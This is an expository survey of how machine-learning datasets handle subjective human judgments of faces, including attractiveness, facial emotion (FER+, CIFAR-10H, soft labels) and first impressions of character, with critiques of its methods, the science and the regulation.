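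Other work partly separates the two changes. In *Modeling Human Attractiveness Judgments*, Luo, Wu and Chang (2025) trained networks on faces of a single race and gender, using SCUT-FBP5500 and a smaller collection of their own. The networks predicted ratings better for new faces from the same group than for faces from other groups. This could happen even if people applied a single standard to everyone, because a network trained only on Asian women's faces has no examples of how the standard applies to white men.

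Studies of people find that agreement across cultures varies with the faces being rated. Hönekopp's ethnically mixed raters gave faces of their own group slightly higher scores, 3.5 on average against 3.3 from raters of other groups, and this barely raised the beholder index. *Congruence in European and Asian perception of Vietnamese facial attractiveness* (2023) found that Czechs of European origin, Czechs of Vietnamese origin, and people in Vietnam did not differ significantly in how attractive they rated Vietnamese faces. In an earlier study by the same team, however, raters in Vietnam judged Czech faces differently from both Czech groups. Because the Vietnamese Czechs judged those faces more like other Czechs than like people in Vietnam, experience with local faces is a more likely explanation than ancestry.

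Liang and colleagues reported a related effect in their own data, with their Asian raters agreeing more about Asian faces than about white ones. The correlation was higher for Asian men's faces (0.78) than for white men's (0.74), but the correlations for women's faces were practically equal. A gap as small as the one for men's faces can arise simply because one set of faces varies more in attractiveness than the other.

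Researchers now use attractiveness predictors mainly to measure other systems. *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards* (2026) uses one trained partly on SCUT-FBP5500 to look for bias in models that score generated images, and *Beauty is in the AI of the beholder* (2026) examines chatbots that rate faces directly. For such work it matters whose taste a predictor has learned, and there are few datasets to choose from. *Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men?* (2026) names only one, AHEAD (2025), as covering a range of ages, genders and races together.

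Alvero and colleagues show how much the choice can change a result. They scored the output of 27 image generators with the two predictors above and a third trained to label celebrity photographs as "attractive" or not. The three predictors' scores for individual images correlated with one another at only 0.41 to 0.51. The SCUT-FBP5500 predictor scored men's faces slightly higher than women's, while the MEBeauty predictor scored women's faces higher by almost a standard deviation. Among 14 ethnic and national groups, the SCUT-FBP5500 predictor ranked faces generated as "White" highest, while the MEBeauty predictor ranked "Korean" faces highest.

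All three predictors gave "Black", "Ethiopian" and "Nigerian" faces the lowest scores. That agreement could reflect how generators draw these faces or a prejudice shared by the people who rated the training photographs, and we cannot tell which from the scores alone. Alvero and colleagues therefore compared generated faces with photographs of real people from the same group, which cancels any constant tendency of a predictor to score one group lower. On all three predictors, generated white and Black faces scored higher than photographs of the same group, but the difference was larger for white faces, so at least part of the gap came from the generators.

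## Facial emotion: training on ten votes per face

Emotion labels such as "sad" and "surprised" can't be averaged the way attractiveness scores can, so models that name the emotion on a face usually learn from a hard label, the answer that most raters gave. In 2016 researchers at Microsoft tested whether a network learns more from all the votes than from the winning answer alone. For their dataset, FER+, ten people judged each of about 35,000 faces. The photographs came from an older dataset whose labels began as search terms.

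### From search terms to votes

As Goodfellow, Erhan and colleagues (2013) report in *Challenges in Representation Learning*, Pierre Luc Carrier and Aaron Courville built the older dataset, FER-2013, with Google's image search. They combined 184 emotion keywords, such as "blissful" and "enraged", with words for gender, age or ethnicity to make nearly 600 queries, and kept the first 1,000 images for each. Software located the faces, and people then removed mislabelled images and some duplicates and corrected the cropping. The contest organisers sorted the keywords into seven categories: anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness, surprise and neutral. The final set has 35,887 faces, each shrunk to 48 by 48 grey pixels. It includes 8,989 happy faces but only 547 disgusted ones.

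A label in FER-2013 thus records which search term found the picture, after a human check. Barsoum, Zhang and colleagues at Microsoft (2016) considered such labels too noisy. *Training Deep Networks for Facial Expression Recognition with Crowd-Sourced Label Distribution* puts their accuracy at 65%, give or take 5 points. But that figure comes from a small experiment in which Ian Goodfellow measured how often people's answers matched the labels, and a mismatch can as easily mean that the person was wrong as that the label was.

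Goodfellow had also collected 1,500 photographs of members of his laboratory acting out the seven expressions, so he knew the intended answer for each. People got only 68% of those right, though poor acting may have lowered that figure. He concluded that any label errors in FER-2013 did not make the task significantly harder for a human. Both figures have margins of 5 points, so the labels could still contain a fair number of errors, but most of the 35% that people got wrong on FER-2013 probably reflects how hard it is to name an expression from a small grey photograph. The network that won the contest matched 71% of the labels.

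FER-2013 had only one label per face, so nobody could tell clear faces from ambiguous ones. Barsoum and colleagues paid crowd workers to judge every face again. Each rater picked one emotion from a list of eight, the original seven plus contempt, and the researchers mixed in questions with known answers to catch careless work. At first they stopped collecting votes as soon as two raters agreed on a face. The labels were still unsatisfactory, so they collected ten votes for every face. They estimate that a vote costs one or two US cents, so the whole dataset would cost roughly $3,600 to $7,200. In the established alternative, the Facial Action Coding System, trained coders record the movements of individual facial muscles, which costs orders of magnitude more.

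### How many raters are enough?

To show that the number of raters matters, Barsoum and colleagues chose 10,000 faces at random and treated the majority of the ten votes as the correct answer. They then calculated how often smaller groups reached the same answer. Three raters matched it on 46% of the faces, five on about 67%, and seven on more than 80%.

The paper does not state where the smaller groups came from, but it mentions no other raters, so they were almost certainly drawn from the same ten. If so, the small group's votes are also included in the full group's majority, which inflates the match. Suppose ten raters choose between two emotions by tossing coins, with ties broken at random. The majority of any seven will match the majority of all ten 81% of the time, although a new group of seven would match it only 50% of the time. A match of 80% is therefore weak evidence that seven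 raters are nearly enough.

The figure for three raters, by contrast, is suspiciously low. The most popular answer among three raters should match the overall majority at least as often as a single rater's answer does. If three raters match it on only 46% of faces, the winning emotion must get less than half of the votes on an average face. Yet the network that Barsoum and colleagues trained on these votes picked the majority answer for 94% of the happy faces and 90% of the neutral ones, which would be very difficult if raters were so divided. Perhaps the researchers counted a small group as wrong whenever it had no clear majority. A better test would compare the majorities of two separate groups of ten, as the split-half method does for average scores.

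### Four ways to train on the same votes

For each face, the network outputs a probability q for each of the eight emotions, and the eight probabilities add up to 1. Training adjusts the network to reduce a *loss*, a number that measures how far its output is from the label. The usual loss for categories is the cross-entropy:

L = −Σ tₖ log qₖ

Here tₖ is the target for emotion k, and the sum runs over all eight emotions. Barsoum and colleagues compared four ways of turning pₖ, the share of raters who chose emotion k, into something the network could learn from:

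- *Majority vote.* The target is 1 for the most popular emotion and 0 for the rest, so L = −log q for the most popular emotion.
- *Multi-label learning.* Every emotion with more than 30% of the votes counts as correct. The loss uses whichever of them the network already considers most likely: L = −log(largest q among the accepted emotions).
- *Probabilistic label drawing.* On each pass through the training data, the program draws one emotion at random, with probabilities equal to the vote shares, and treats it as the only correct answer. For that pass, L = −log q for the drawn emotion.
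- *Full distribution.* The vote shares themselves are the target, which makes this a soft label: L = −Σ pₖ log qₖ.

Suppose six raters call a face neutral, three call it sad and one calls it angry. Before training, Barsoum and colleagues discarded votes for any emotion chosen "less than once", which presumably means no more than once. Without the vote for anger, the shares are two thirds neutral and one third sad. The table gives the loss for three possible outputs of the network, using natural logarithms.

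| Training scheme | Sure of neutral (98% neutral, 1% sad) | Split like the votes (67% neutral, 33% sad) | Sure of sad (1% neutral, 98% sad) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 0.02 | 0.41 | 4.61 |
| Multi-label learning | 0.02 | 0.41 | 0.02 |
| Label drawing, average over many passes | 1.55 | 0.64 | 3.08 |
| Full distribution | 1.55 | 0.64 | 3.08 |

Majority voting trains the network to assign all the probability to neutral, exactly as it would if all ten raters had agreed. Multi-label learning is meant to allow for mixed emotions, but it penalises an output that splits the probability between neutral and sad. The loss is lowest when all the probability is on one of the two, and it is the same for either.

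The full distribution is the only target that directly asks for the split. To see why, write the loss as two parts:

−Σ pₖ log qₖ = −Σ pₖ log pₖ + Σ pₖ log(pₖ/qₖ)

The first part depends only on the votes, so training cannot change it. The second part is zero when the network's probabilities equal the vote shares and positive otherwise. The smallest possible loss for this face is therefore the first part, 0.64, which is above zero because the raters disagreed.

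Label drawing has the same average loss as training on the full vote distribution, since label k is drawn with probability pₖ and contributes −log qₖ when drawn. But each pass uses only one label for a face, such as "sad", so the updates are noisier.

If the stray vote for anger stays in, sadness has exactly 30% of the votes. Multi-label learning requires more than 30%, so it would accept only neutral and treat this face the same way majority voting does.

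### A small gain, measured against the majority

Barsoum and colleagues trained the same network five times with each scheme. Label drawing and the full distribution each gave an accuracy just over one percentage point higher than majority voting, a statistically significant difference. The difference between those two schemes was within the variation from run to run. Multi-label learning did worse than both.

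Results for individual emotions were much more uneven. For each emotion, the table shows how often the best network, trained with label drawing, recognised faces with that majority label.

| Majority label | Share recognised | Most common mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Happiness | 94% | Neutral |
| Neutral | 90% | Sadness |
| Surprise | 87% | Neutral |
| Anger | 82% | Neutral |
| Sadness | 68% | Neutral |
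| Fear | 52% | Surprise |
| Disgust | 26% | Anger |
| Contempt | 4% | Neutral |

The percentages for contempt are all multiples of one twenty-fourth, so the test set apparently had only 24 such faces, and the network recognised one of them. Barsoum and colleagues blame the small number of training examples for the poor results on contempt and disgust. Hard labels make that shortage worse, because a face that four raters find contemptuous and five find neutral counts only as neutral. Soft labels keep those four votes for training, but they still don't count in the test.

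Barsoum and colleagues argued that one label per face loses information, yet they scored every network by whether its top answer matched the majority vote. On the face with six votes for neutral, a network that is certain of neutral gets the same credit as one that reproduces the split, and a network that answers "sad" gets none, although three people gave that answer. The gain of one percentage point therefore measures only how much soft labels help a network match the majority. The researchers suspect that multi-label learning did poorly because the network was trained to accept several answers and then tested on one.

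Hard labels force a network to separate faces that may look almost the same, such as one that raters called neutral rather than sad by five votes to four and another that they called sad rather than neutral by the same margin. A large network can do this by memorising details of the photographs that don't help it classify new faces. Soft labels for the two faces would be similar, so the network would have less to memorise.

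Aung and Whitehill, in *Harnessing Label Uncertainty to Improve Modeling*, found evidence of this effect in a detector of how engaged students look. They used 10,698 images of 20 students, most of them judged by three to five raters on a scale from 1 to 4. The loss on new faces kept falling with soft labels, but with hard labels it began to rise about halfway through training, a sign of memorising. Blurring the hard labels by giving every category a small equal share produced only some of the same benefit. So part of the advantage comes from discouraging overconfidence in general, and the actual votes seem to add more.

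Their hard labels were rounded averages, which, unlike majority votes, can land on a level that no rater chose. One face had 57% of its votes at level 1, 14% at level 3 and 29% at level 4, so its rounded average was 2. Even so, soft labels raised accuracy only from 56.4% to 57.5%, a gain about the same size as in FER+ and not statistically significant. The predicted probabilities did clearly improve, with their cross-entropy against the raters' votes falling from 1.59 to 1.10.

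### Photographs that have a right answer

When raters disagree about a face, it is hard to know whether the expression is mixed, the photograph is blurred, or the raters have different ideas of what sadness looks like. Photographs of objects are simpler because the correct label doesn't depend on the votes: a photograph of a deer shows a deer even if some raters choose another label. Peterson, Battleday and colleagues (2019) used such photographs in *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust* to test soft labels on a large scale.

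The researchers used the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10, a standard collection of colour photographs in ten categories, including cats, dogs, ships and trucks. They considered the images' small size, 32 by 32 pixels, an advantage because people rarely disagree about sharp photographs of distinct objects. Each of 2,571 participants sorted 200 images into the ten categories. An obvious image appeared after every 20 trials as an attention check, and the researchers excluded the 14 people who scored below 75% on these. That left 511,400 judgments, or about 51 per image. About 30% of the images accounted for most of the disagreement. The soft labels made from these judgments are called CIFAR-10H.

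Peterson and colleagues trained eight kinds of network on these images, once with the votes and once with the original hard labels. They then tested the networks on other collections that were increasingly different from the training images. In the most different collection, the deer category included ibexes and gazelles, and the horse category included zebras.

| Test images | Accuracy, hard labels | Accuracy, soft labels | Cross-entropy, hard labels | Cross-entropy, soft labels |
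|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other CIFAR-10 images | 83.5% | 84.5% | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| Distant relatives (ibexes, zebras and so on) | 49.4% | 51.4% | 2.9 | 1.8 |

Soft labels improved accuracy by one or two percentage points, much as in FER+, and again had a larger effect on the predicted probabilities. Networks trained on the votes were much less confident when they were wrong and only slightly less confident when they were right. Their second-ranked labels matched people's second choices about 5% more often.

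In another experiment, Peterson and colleagues trained the networks on all 50,000 ordinary CIFAR-10 training images, then continued with either the votes or hard labels. The benefit of the votes depended on which labels the networks were tested against. For DenseNet, continuing with the votes instead of hard labels reduced the cross-entropy against other people's votes from 0.59 to 0.32, but raised it slightly against the official categories, from 0.14 to 0.17. Human uncertainty can make a network that has already seen many correctly labelled images a little too cautious about ordinary pictures. However, the votes still helped on a newer set of similar photographs.

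The robustness in the paper's title refers partly to resistance to *adversarial* changes, which are small alterations to an image calculated to make the network fail. The simpler of two attacks shifts every pixel once in the direction that raises the loss. After this attack, networks trained on the votes (soft labels) had about half the loss of those trained on hard labels, so they were harder to push into confident mistakes. Soft labels gave higher accuracy in five of the eight networks, lower in two and the same in one, and the largest improvement was from 17% to 29%. The stronger attack repeats the calculation many times, and it reduced accuracy to 0% with hard labels and 1% with soft ones.

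### When soft labels help

In *A Case for Soft Loss Functions*, Uma, Fornaciari and colleagues (2020) asked whether these benefits depend on having 51 careful judgments per image. They compared CIFAR-10H with two datasets that had fewer and less accurate votes. Raters marked parts of speech in tweets for one, and sorted scene photographs into types such as coast, forest and highway for the other, LabelMe. All three datasets also have reference labels, which the researchers used to check the raters and score the models.

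| Dataset | Votes per item | Average rater accuracy | Model trained on majority votes | Model trained on soft labels | Model trained on reference labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech in tweets | 5 | 68% | 77.9% | 80.0% | 89.2% |
| Scenes (LabelMe) | 2.5 | 69% | 80.4% | 84.9% | 97.2% |
| Objects (CIFAR-10H) | 51 | 95% | 65.7% | 66.6% | 65.2% |

Soft labels did better than majority votes and Dawid–Skene labels on all three tasks, so they seem a sensible choice when a developer has only votes. But they did better than reference labels only on CIFAR-10H, where raters were numerous and accurate. On the other two tasks, correct labels helped far more than a record of the raters' disagreement. A method that learns each rater's typical errors while training the network did better still on CIFAR-10H, with 68.3%.

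CIFAR-10H also contains images that most raters labeled incorrectly. Uma and colleagues show a photo of a deer that 33 people labeled a dog, 13 a deer and 4 a horse. A hard label from this vote would train the network to call the deer a dog, whereas the soft label gives "deer" about a quarter of the weight.

With few votes, even a soft label can give the correct answer zero probability. This happened for 11% of the items in the two noisier datasets, where no rater chose the correct answer. Uma and colleagues got better results on those datasets by raising e to the power of each vote count and rescaling the results to add up to 1, because this leaves every category with some probability. The same conversion reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10H. It exaggerates the winning answer's lead as votes accumulate, and ten votes are enough for that to matter. The face with six votes for neutral, three for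 sad and one for angry would become 94% neutral and 5% sad, which is close to a hard label.

FER+ falls between these datasets in the number of votes, but nobody can compare its raters' accuracy with theirs because its faces have no reference labels. More votes or a sharper photograph would show that the supposed dog is a deer, but when a face looks neutral to six people and sad to three, it isn't obvious what further evidence would show which it is.

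### Expressed, felt and evoked emotion

Part of the difficulty is that "the emotion in this picture" can mean different things. The *expressed* emotion is what a person's face and body appear to convey, the *felt* emotion is what the person actually feels, and the *evoked* emotion is the viewer's response. An actor weeping on stage expresses grief, may feel pleased with the performance, and may move the audience to pity. The FER+ raters judged expressed emotion.

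Xing, Gao and colleagues (2026) measured agreement on two of these for *EmoGenie*, a collection of 6,400 AI-generated images. Fifteen raters judged each image. For half the images they named the emotion the depicted person expressed, and for the other half the emotion the picture evoked in them. On a measure that, like kappa, corrects for chance, agreement was 0.68 for expressed emotion and 0.45 for evoked emotion. The gap is in the expected direction, but it is only a rough guide because the two halves had different images and different lists of emotions.

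The people in these pictures don't exist, so they had no feelings for the raters to detect. The raters still agreed fairly well, so agreement about an expression is not evidence about what the person feels.

When raters disagree about the emotion a picture evokes, it is often because they felt different things. Ye, Li and colleagues (2017) point out in *Probabilistic Multigraph Modeling for Improving the Quality of Crowdsourced Affective Data* that there is no correct answer to how a picture makes someone feel, and that many pictures may have no consensus emotion. But some of the variation comes from people who click at random for money, and a researcher needs to remove it.

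Their solution is to model two properties of each rater. *Reliability* is how likely the person is to answer seriously, and *regularity* is how often the person agrees with other serious answers. The model estimates both from the pattern of agreement between pairs of raters across the whole dataset, without assuming a true label for any image. A thoughtful person with unusual feelings can therefore be reliable but irregular. The Dawid–Skene method does not make this distinction. Developers who now use vision-language models to predict viewers' emotions face the same question of whose response to predict.

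Even for expressed emotion, letting each rater choose only one label hides whether they saw a mixture. Three votes out of ten for sadness might mean that three people saw a sad face and seven saw no sadness, or that all ten saw a mostly neutral face with a trace of sadness and had to pick one word. Barsoum and colleagues acknowledge that, for this reason, their vote shares may not reflect the mixture of emotions in a face.

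Bryant, Deng and colleagues, in *Multi-Dimensional, Nuanced and Subjective*, avoided the problem by having nine raters score how happy, angry, surprised, sad, fearful and disgusted each of 1,000 faces looked, on a five-point scale from "not at all" to "extremely". These scores distinguish a faintly sad face, which everyone gives a low score for sadness, from one that raters disagree about, which some give a high score and others none. FER+ would record both faces in the same way. The researchers found that five or six raters per face were enough, compared with 40 for an earlier dataset that built up a mixture from single choices. Some faces remained ambiguous, and the researchers recommend describing these with a range of scores instead of a single value.

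### Do faces show what people feel?

Companies that sell emotion recognition have often claimed to detect what people feel. Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues (2019) cite Microsoft, which claimed on its website to detect a person's feelings from video of their face and said that emotions such as anger and contempt were "universally communicated" by particular expressions. Their paper, *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered*, reviews the evidence for this view, focusing on anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness and surprise.

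The review found that people smile when happy and scowl when angry more often than chance would predict, but the link is weak in both directions. People express the same emotion in different ways (which the review calls "limited reliability"), and the same expression accompanies different emotions or none ("lack of specificity"). For example, a scowl may just mean that someone is concentrating. The review also found limited generalizability, because researchers have not sufficiently documented the effects of culture and context.

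Lisa Feldman Barrett, the lead author, said in The Times' *Scientists frown at technology's ability to read facial expressions* (2019) that angry people scowl about 25% of the time. A perfect scowl detector would therefore miss about three quarters of angry moments. The number of false alarms would depend on how often people scowl for other reasons. Suppose a person is angry 5% of the time and scowls during 5% of all other moments. In 10,000 moments there would be 125 angry scowls and 475 others, so only about one scowl in five would indicate anger. Scowling would still be five times as likely during anger as at other times, so an expression can be informative on average but still be a poor basis for judging one person.

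Laboratory studies that ask people to pose an emotion tend to make the link between emotion and expression look stronger, since participants may produce the expression they think belongs to the emotion's name. *Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions, when portraying emotional states* (2021) instead used photographs of actors who had responded to detailed scenarios. Of 13 emotions, the actors portrayed only fear, happiness and surprise with moderate reliability and specificity. Viewers also judged the photographs differently when they knew the scenario. FER+ raters saw only a cropped face, so their votes may differ from what the same people would have concluded if they had been present.

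Culture may affect the votes too. *Emotion Perception in Hadza Hunter-Gatherers* (2020) tested Hadza people in northern Tanzania and found little evidence that they recognise the emotions many psychologists consider universal. If culture does affect the votes, agreement among crowd workers partly reflects what they have learned to associate with emotion words. The image searches behind FER-2013 would strengthen this effect, because they returned pictures that someone had already connected with a word such as "enraged".

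The disputed view goes back to the psychologist Paul Ekman, who proposed that six emotions have characteristic expressions in every culture. Barrett and colleagues describe his successors as holding that each emotion has a typical expression that varies around a core, and that other processes can alter or hide it. People follow social rules about what to show, suppress expressions on purpose, and have local "dialects" of expression. On this account, anger can have a universal expression even if angry people scowl at a low rate. Bryant and colleagues think Ekman's view has largely held up, but they note that the dispute is unresolved.

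This reply is a better defense of the theory than of the software. If an employee smiles at a customer because the job requires it, software that analyzes only the smile will misjudge the employee's emotion, whether or not anger has a core expression. Both sides accept that a face can mislead, and a developer would need evidence about the situation to correct for it.

Cowen, Sauter and colleagues (2019) raise a different objection in *Mapping the Passions*, published in the same journal issue as the review. They argue that people distinguish dozens of emotions and express them with blends of face, voice and body, so the failure of six stereotyped expressions does not show that faces are uninformative. Later work from this school, *How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures* (2024), analysed 45,231 videos of people reacting in North America, Europe and Japan, and found 12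 dimensions of facial expression that distinguish emotional experiences.

That is the right kind of evidence for a claim about felt emotion, because it compares faces with experience instead of with other people's guesses. But it gives little support to models trained on FER+, which labels still photographs with eight categories and has no information about what anyone felt. A relationship found across thousands of recordings can also be too weak to reveal what one person felt on one occasion. A developer who uses recognised happiness as a reward for another system will be rewarding whatever makes people look happy to the raters.

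### The European ban at work and in schools

In 2019 the Association for Psychological Science's *Weaknesses in Emotion Expression Research Outlined in New Report* said that organisations were testing or deploying emotion recognition for uses including surveillance, hiring, clinical diagnosis and market research. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 bans the sale or use of AI systems to infer people's emotions in workplaces or educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban has applied since 2 February 2025, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Emotion recognition elsewhere generally remains legal, but the Act classes it as high-risk.

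In the Act's preamble, lawmakers expressed serious concerns about the scientific basis for inferring emotions. They named limited reliability, lack of specificity and limited generalisability as key shortcomings, the same three that Barrett and colleagues had listed. They also argued that such systems are intrusive and can lead to discrimination, and that employees and students are in a weak position to object. These arguments would apply even to a system that worked perfectly, so better labels alone would not answer them.

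The Act also separates expressed from felt emotion. Using a person's smile to infer that they are happy counts as emotion recognition, but merely detecting an obvious expression, such as a smile or a frown, does not.

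## First impressions of character: judgments that agree and are often wrong

People who see a stranger's face for a fifth of a second judge how trustworthy it looks much as they do with unlimited time, according to *Face evaluation* (Todorov, Oh and colleagues, 2025), a review of two decades of research. *Deep models of superficial face judgments* (Peterson, Uddenberg and colleagues, 2022) presents models that predict such impressions, and describes judgments of character from faces as consistent across people but "generally inaccurate". The models' predictions are therefore a poor guide to a person's actual character, even though the human judgments behind them agree closely.

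### A million judgments of people who don't exist

The dataset, One Million Impressions, contains 1,004 computer-generated faces. They come from StyleGAN2, an image generator that turns a list of 512 numbers into a realistic portrait and was trained on 70,000 photographs from Flickr. The researchers generated about 10,000 faces from random numbers and kept the first thousand or so that had no obvious flaws.

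They then recruited 4,157 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. In each session, a rater used a slider to judge 100 faces on one of 34 attributes. Twenty of the faces appeared twice to check the rater's consistency. At least 30 people judged each face on each attribute, for a total of 1,020,000 judgments. Some attributes are fairly objective, such as age. Others concern character or beliefs ("trustworthy", "smart", "believes in god"), and a few depend entirely on the rater ("familiar", "looks like you"). The label for each face is the average rating.

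For each attribute, the researchers predicted the label y from the face's 512 numbers:

y = w₀ + w₁z₁ + … + w₅₁₂z₅₁₂

With so many weights and only about 1,000 faces, an ordinary regression would partly fit the noise in the ratings. The researchers therefore used ridge regression, which minimises the sum of the squared prediction errors plus a penalty, λ(w₁² + … + w₅₁₂²), that keeps the weights small. They tested each model on faces not used to fit its weights.

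The weights also give a direction in which to change a face. Adding β times each weight to the corresponding number gives z′ = z + βw, which raises the predicted rating by β(w₁² + … + w₅₁₂²). The generator then produces the new face from z′. To alter a real photograph, the researchers first search for the numbers that make the generator reproduce it.

Twenty experiments with 1,000 new participants tested whether this works. Each experiment used 50 faces in three versions, set to the average rating for an attribute and to half a standard deviation above and below it. Participants' ratings rose as intended in 19 of the 20 experiments. The exception was "familiar" in photographs of real people. This is stronger evidence than a correlation because it shows that the features the models pick up affect people's impressions.

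### How close the models came to the ceiling

Peterson and colleagues report R², the share of the variance in average ratings that a model accounts for. For most attributes it was between just above 0.5 and almost 0.8, but it was lower for "typical", "familiar" and "gay". They concluded that their models' accuracy approached the limit set by disagreement among raters.

To estimate that limit, they randomly split the ratings of each face into two halves of about 15 and computed the correlation ρ between the halves' averages. They repeated this 100 times and used the mean of ρ² as the ceiling. They describe no adjustment for the full group of 30.

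This ceiling is too low, because ρ² is the R² that one group of 15 people would reach when predicting another group's average. A perfect model's correlation with the labels could reach the usual noise ceiling of √R, where R is the labels' reliability. Its R² could therefore reach R, which is 2ρ/(1 + ρ) for the full group of 30.

The table shows how much difference this makes for 30 raters. It uses the correlations between single raters that Kramer and colleagues found for three questions about unfamiliar faces.

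| Question | Correlation between two raters | Correlation between halves (ρ) | Ceiling as ρ² | Correct ceiling for R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Masculinity | 0.79 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| Dominance | 0.37 | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| Resemblance to rater's parent | 0.08 | 0.57 | 0.32 | 0.72 |

For a trait with as much agreement as dominance, a model with an R² of 0.75 would seem to be 0.06 below the ceiling when it was really 0.20 below. The published models probably have more room to improve than the paper suggests. Another sign of this is that predictions for every attribute except masculinity were still improving with added faces when the researchers reached 1,000.

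The error is largest where raters agree least, which matters for how Peterson and colleagues explain the results for "familiar" and "looks like you", the two attributes with the smallest gaps between model and ceiling. They inferred that the models were adequate and that the answers depend mostly on personal experience. A face seems familiar if it resembles people the rater knows, and each rater knows different people. Averaging cancels most of these differences and leaves what raters have in common. For "looks like you", this may be little more than the group's racial make-up. About 70% of the raters described themselves as White, and faces that looked White also tended to score higher on both attributes.

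The explanation is plausible, but the small gap is weak evidence for it. If raters agreed as little as Kramer's students did about their parents, a model with an R² of 0.32 would appear perfect even though its R² could still rise by 0.40.

Raising the number of ratings per face from 5 to 30 helped considerably, improving predictions for nearly all attributes, though least for masculinity and age. The Spearman–Brown formula predicts this pattern. With a correlation of 0.37 between raters, the reliability of their average rises from 0.75 to 0.95, but with a correlation of 0.79 it is already 0.95 with five raters. Some of the gain may come from the test ratings, because averages over more raters are also easier to predict.

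### What the agreement is about

A model of trustworthiness could reach even the correct ceiling and still provide no information about who can be trusted. The faces in One Million Impressions don't belong to real people, so the raters could not have been detecting anyone's honesty. In the experiments with real photographs, moving a portrait along the learned direction made the person look more trustworthy, although their character had not changed. On the dataset's download page, Peterson and colleagues warn users that the ratings reflect biases and stereotypes that the raters share.

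Some judgments from faces are informative, even if such judgments are "generally inaccurate." Kramer and colleagues cite evidence that strangers estimate age well from photographs and judge trustworthiness and dominance with some, usually slight, accuracy. They add that the result depends heavily on which photograph of a person the raters see. Wei and Stillwell's intelligence ratings fit this description, since they were reliable but only weakly related to test scores.

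Accuracy is also hard to check when impressions influence the outcome. *A Cautionary Note on Predicting Social Judgments from Faces* (Keles, Lin and Adolphs, 2021) cites studies in which candidates who looked more competent tended to win elections. If voters favour such candidates, a model of impressions could predict the winners without detecting competence. Court sentences may also depend partly on how a defendant looks, so they could present the same problem.

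These effects are a good reason to study first impressions. In *Convolutional Neural Networks for Subjective Face Attributes*, McCurrie, Beletti and colleagues (2018) trained networks on average ratings of trustworthiness, dominance, age and IQ. They said they were modelling people's perceptions, not the traits themselves. Comparing the average ratings of two separate groups gave an R² of 0.93 for trustworthiness and 0.88 for dominance, and they concluded that there was something for a network to learn. Their best networks reached an R² of only 0.43 for trustworthiness and 0.46 for dominance.

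The conclusion is sound because it claims only that stable average impressions exist and that a network can predict part of them. A psychologist could use such a model to create faces for an experiment on bias, and a person choosing a profile picture could use it to see how strangers might react. But an employer who used its scores to screen applicants for honesty would be treating the raters' prejudices as facts about the applicants.

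The technology doesn't prevent that use. Peterson and colleagues hold a patent on their method and warn that subtle changes to someone's face may be hard to detect. Anyone can download *face-trait-transformer*, a software package trained on their data that scores a photograph on all 34 attributes. Its description calls these "perceived" traits, but a user can easily drop the word when passing on the scores.

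### Other faces and neighbouring traits

Peterson and colleagues measured R² on faces from the same generator, and ratings from the same pool of people, as their training data. In a harder test, Keles and colleagues fitted models to ratings of 183 studio portraits of white people with neutral expressions, then tried them on five other collections with different raters. These collections included computer-generated faces and everyday photographs from Facebook.

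The choice of facial features made a large difference. Models using features from a face-recognition network had an average rank correlation of 0.55 with the new ratings. Features from an object-recognition network gave 0.43, and measurements such as eye size and nose width gave 0.38. When the researchers removed the hair or colour from the test photographs, or evened out their brightness, the correlation fell by an average of 0.05 for the face-recognition features and 0.28 for the object-recognition features. The models using object-recognition features had evidently relied on details of the photographs that have little to do with the face.

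Even the best models did not separate one trait from another. In one collection, the model fitted to trustworthiness was better at predicting how feminine and how criminal people looked than how trustworthy they looked. Keles and colleagues note that two to four underlying dimensions typically account for more than 70% of the variance in ratings of many traits, so a model of one trait will often predict others.

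One Million Impressions has the same problem. Its average ratings of trustworthiness and dominance correlate at −0.81, compared with about −0.2 in earlier studies. A model that measured only how dominant a face looks could account for up to 0.81², or 66%, of the variance in trustworthiness ratings. That is within the range of R² values Peterson and colleagues report for most attributes, so a high R² alone does not show that a model is measuring trustworthiness rather than dominance.

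Peterson and colleagues offer a partial remedy. If s is the direction for one attribute and t the direction for another, they subtract from s the part that lies along t:

s − t(s · t)/(t · t)

Moving a face along the new direction leaves the predicted value of the second attribute unchanged. In an example from Todorov and colleagues, faces changed to look more "electable" also look more dominant, but after the correction they acquire more positive expressions instead. The correction can only remove traits that the researchers measured.

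### Models of one person's impressions

Average impressions of a face's trustworthiness are stable across time and region. Todorov and colleagues report a correlation of 0.88 between ratings of the same faces from two samples more than ten years apart, and correlations of 0.71 to 0.96 between 11 regions of the world. But they also report that differences between faces explain less than 10% of the meaningful variance in individual judgments of trustworthiness. The rest comes from raters' private tastes and how trusting each rater is overall. Only simpler judgments, such as those of age and masculinity, are mostly shared among raters.

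Kramer and colleagues had estimated a much larger shared part for trustworthiness, 59% for unfamiliar faces. The estimates differ partly because Kramer's team left out how generously each rater scores overall, which Todorov and colleagues count toward the individual part. Kramer's photographs also included smiles, which tend to make people look more trustworthy, and only ten students rated them.

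Average ratings hide differences between raters, so Albohn, Uddenberg and Todorov (2025) built a separate model for each participant. *Supporting Information for Individualized Models of Social Judgments and Context-Dependent Representations* describes the procedure. A participant sorts several hundred generated faces into categories such as "attractive", "unattractive" and "neither". The researchers then average the numbers the generator uses to represent the faces in each category, which gives A for attractive, B for unattractive and N for neither. The direction A − B represents what this participant finds attractive, and N + C(A − B) produces a face that shows it more strongly as C increases. N also varies between participants, because they differ in which faces they consider neutral.

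To test the models, participants rated faces made with their own model and with other people's. The table shows how much their ratings rose per unit of C.

| Judgment | Raters | Own model | Other people's models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Masculinity | 33 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Age | 34 | 0.48 | 0.43 |
| Attractiveness | 24 | 0.45 | 0.27 |
| Familiarity | 19 | 0.21 | 0.01 |

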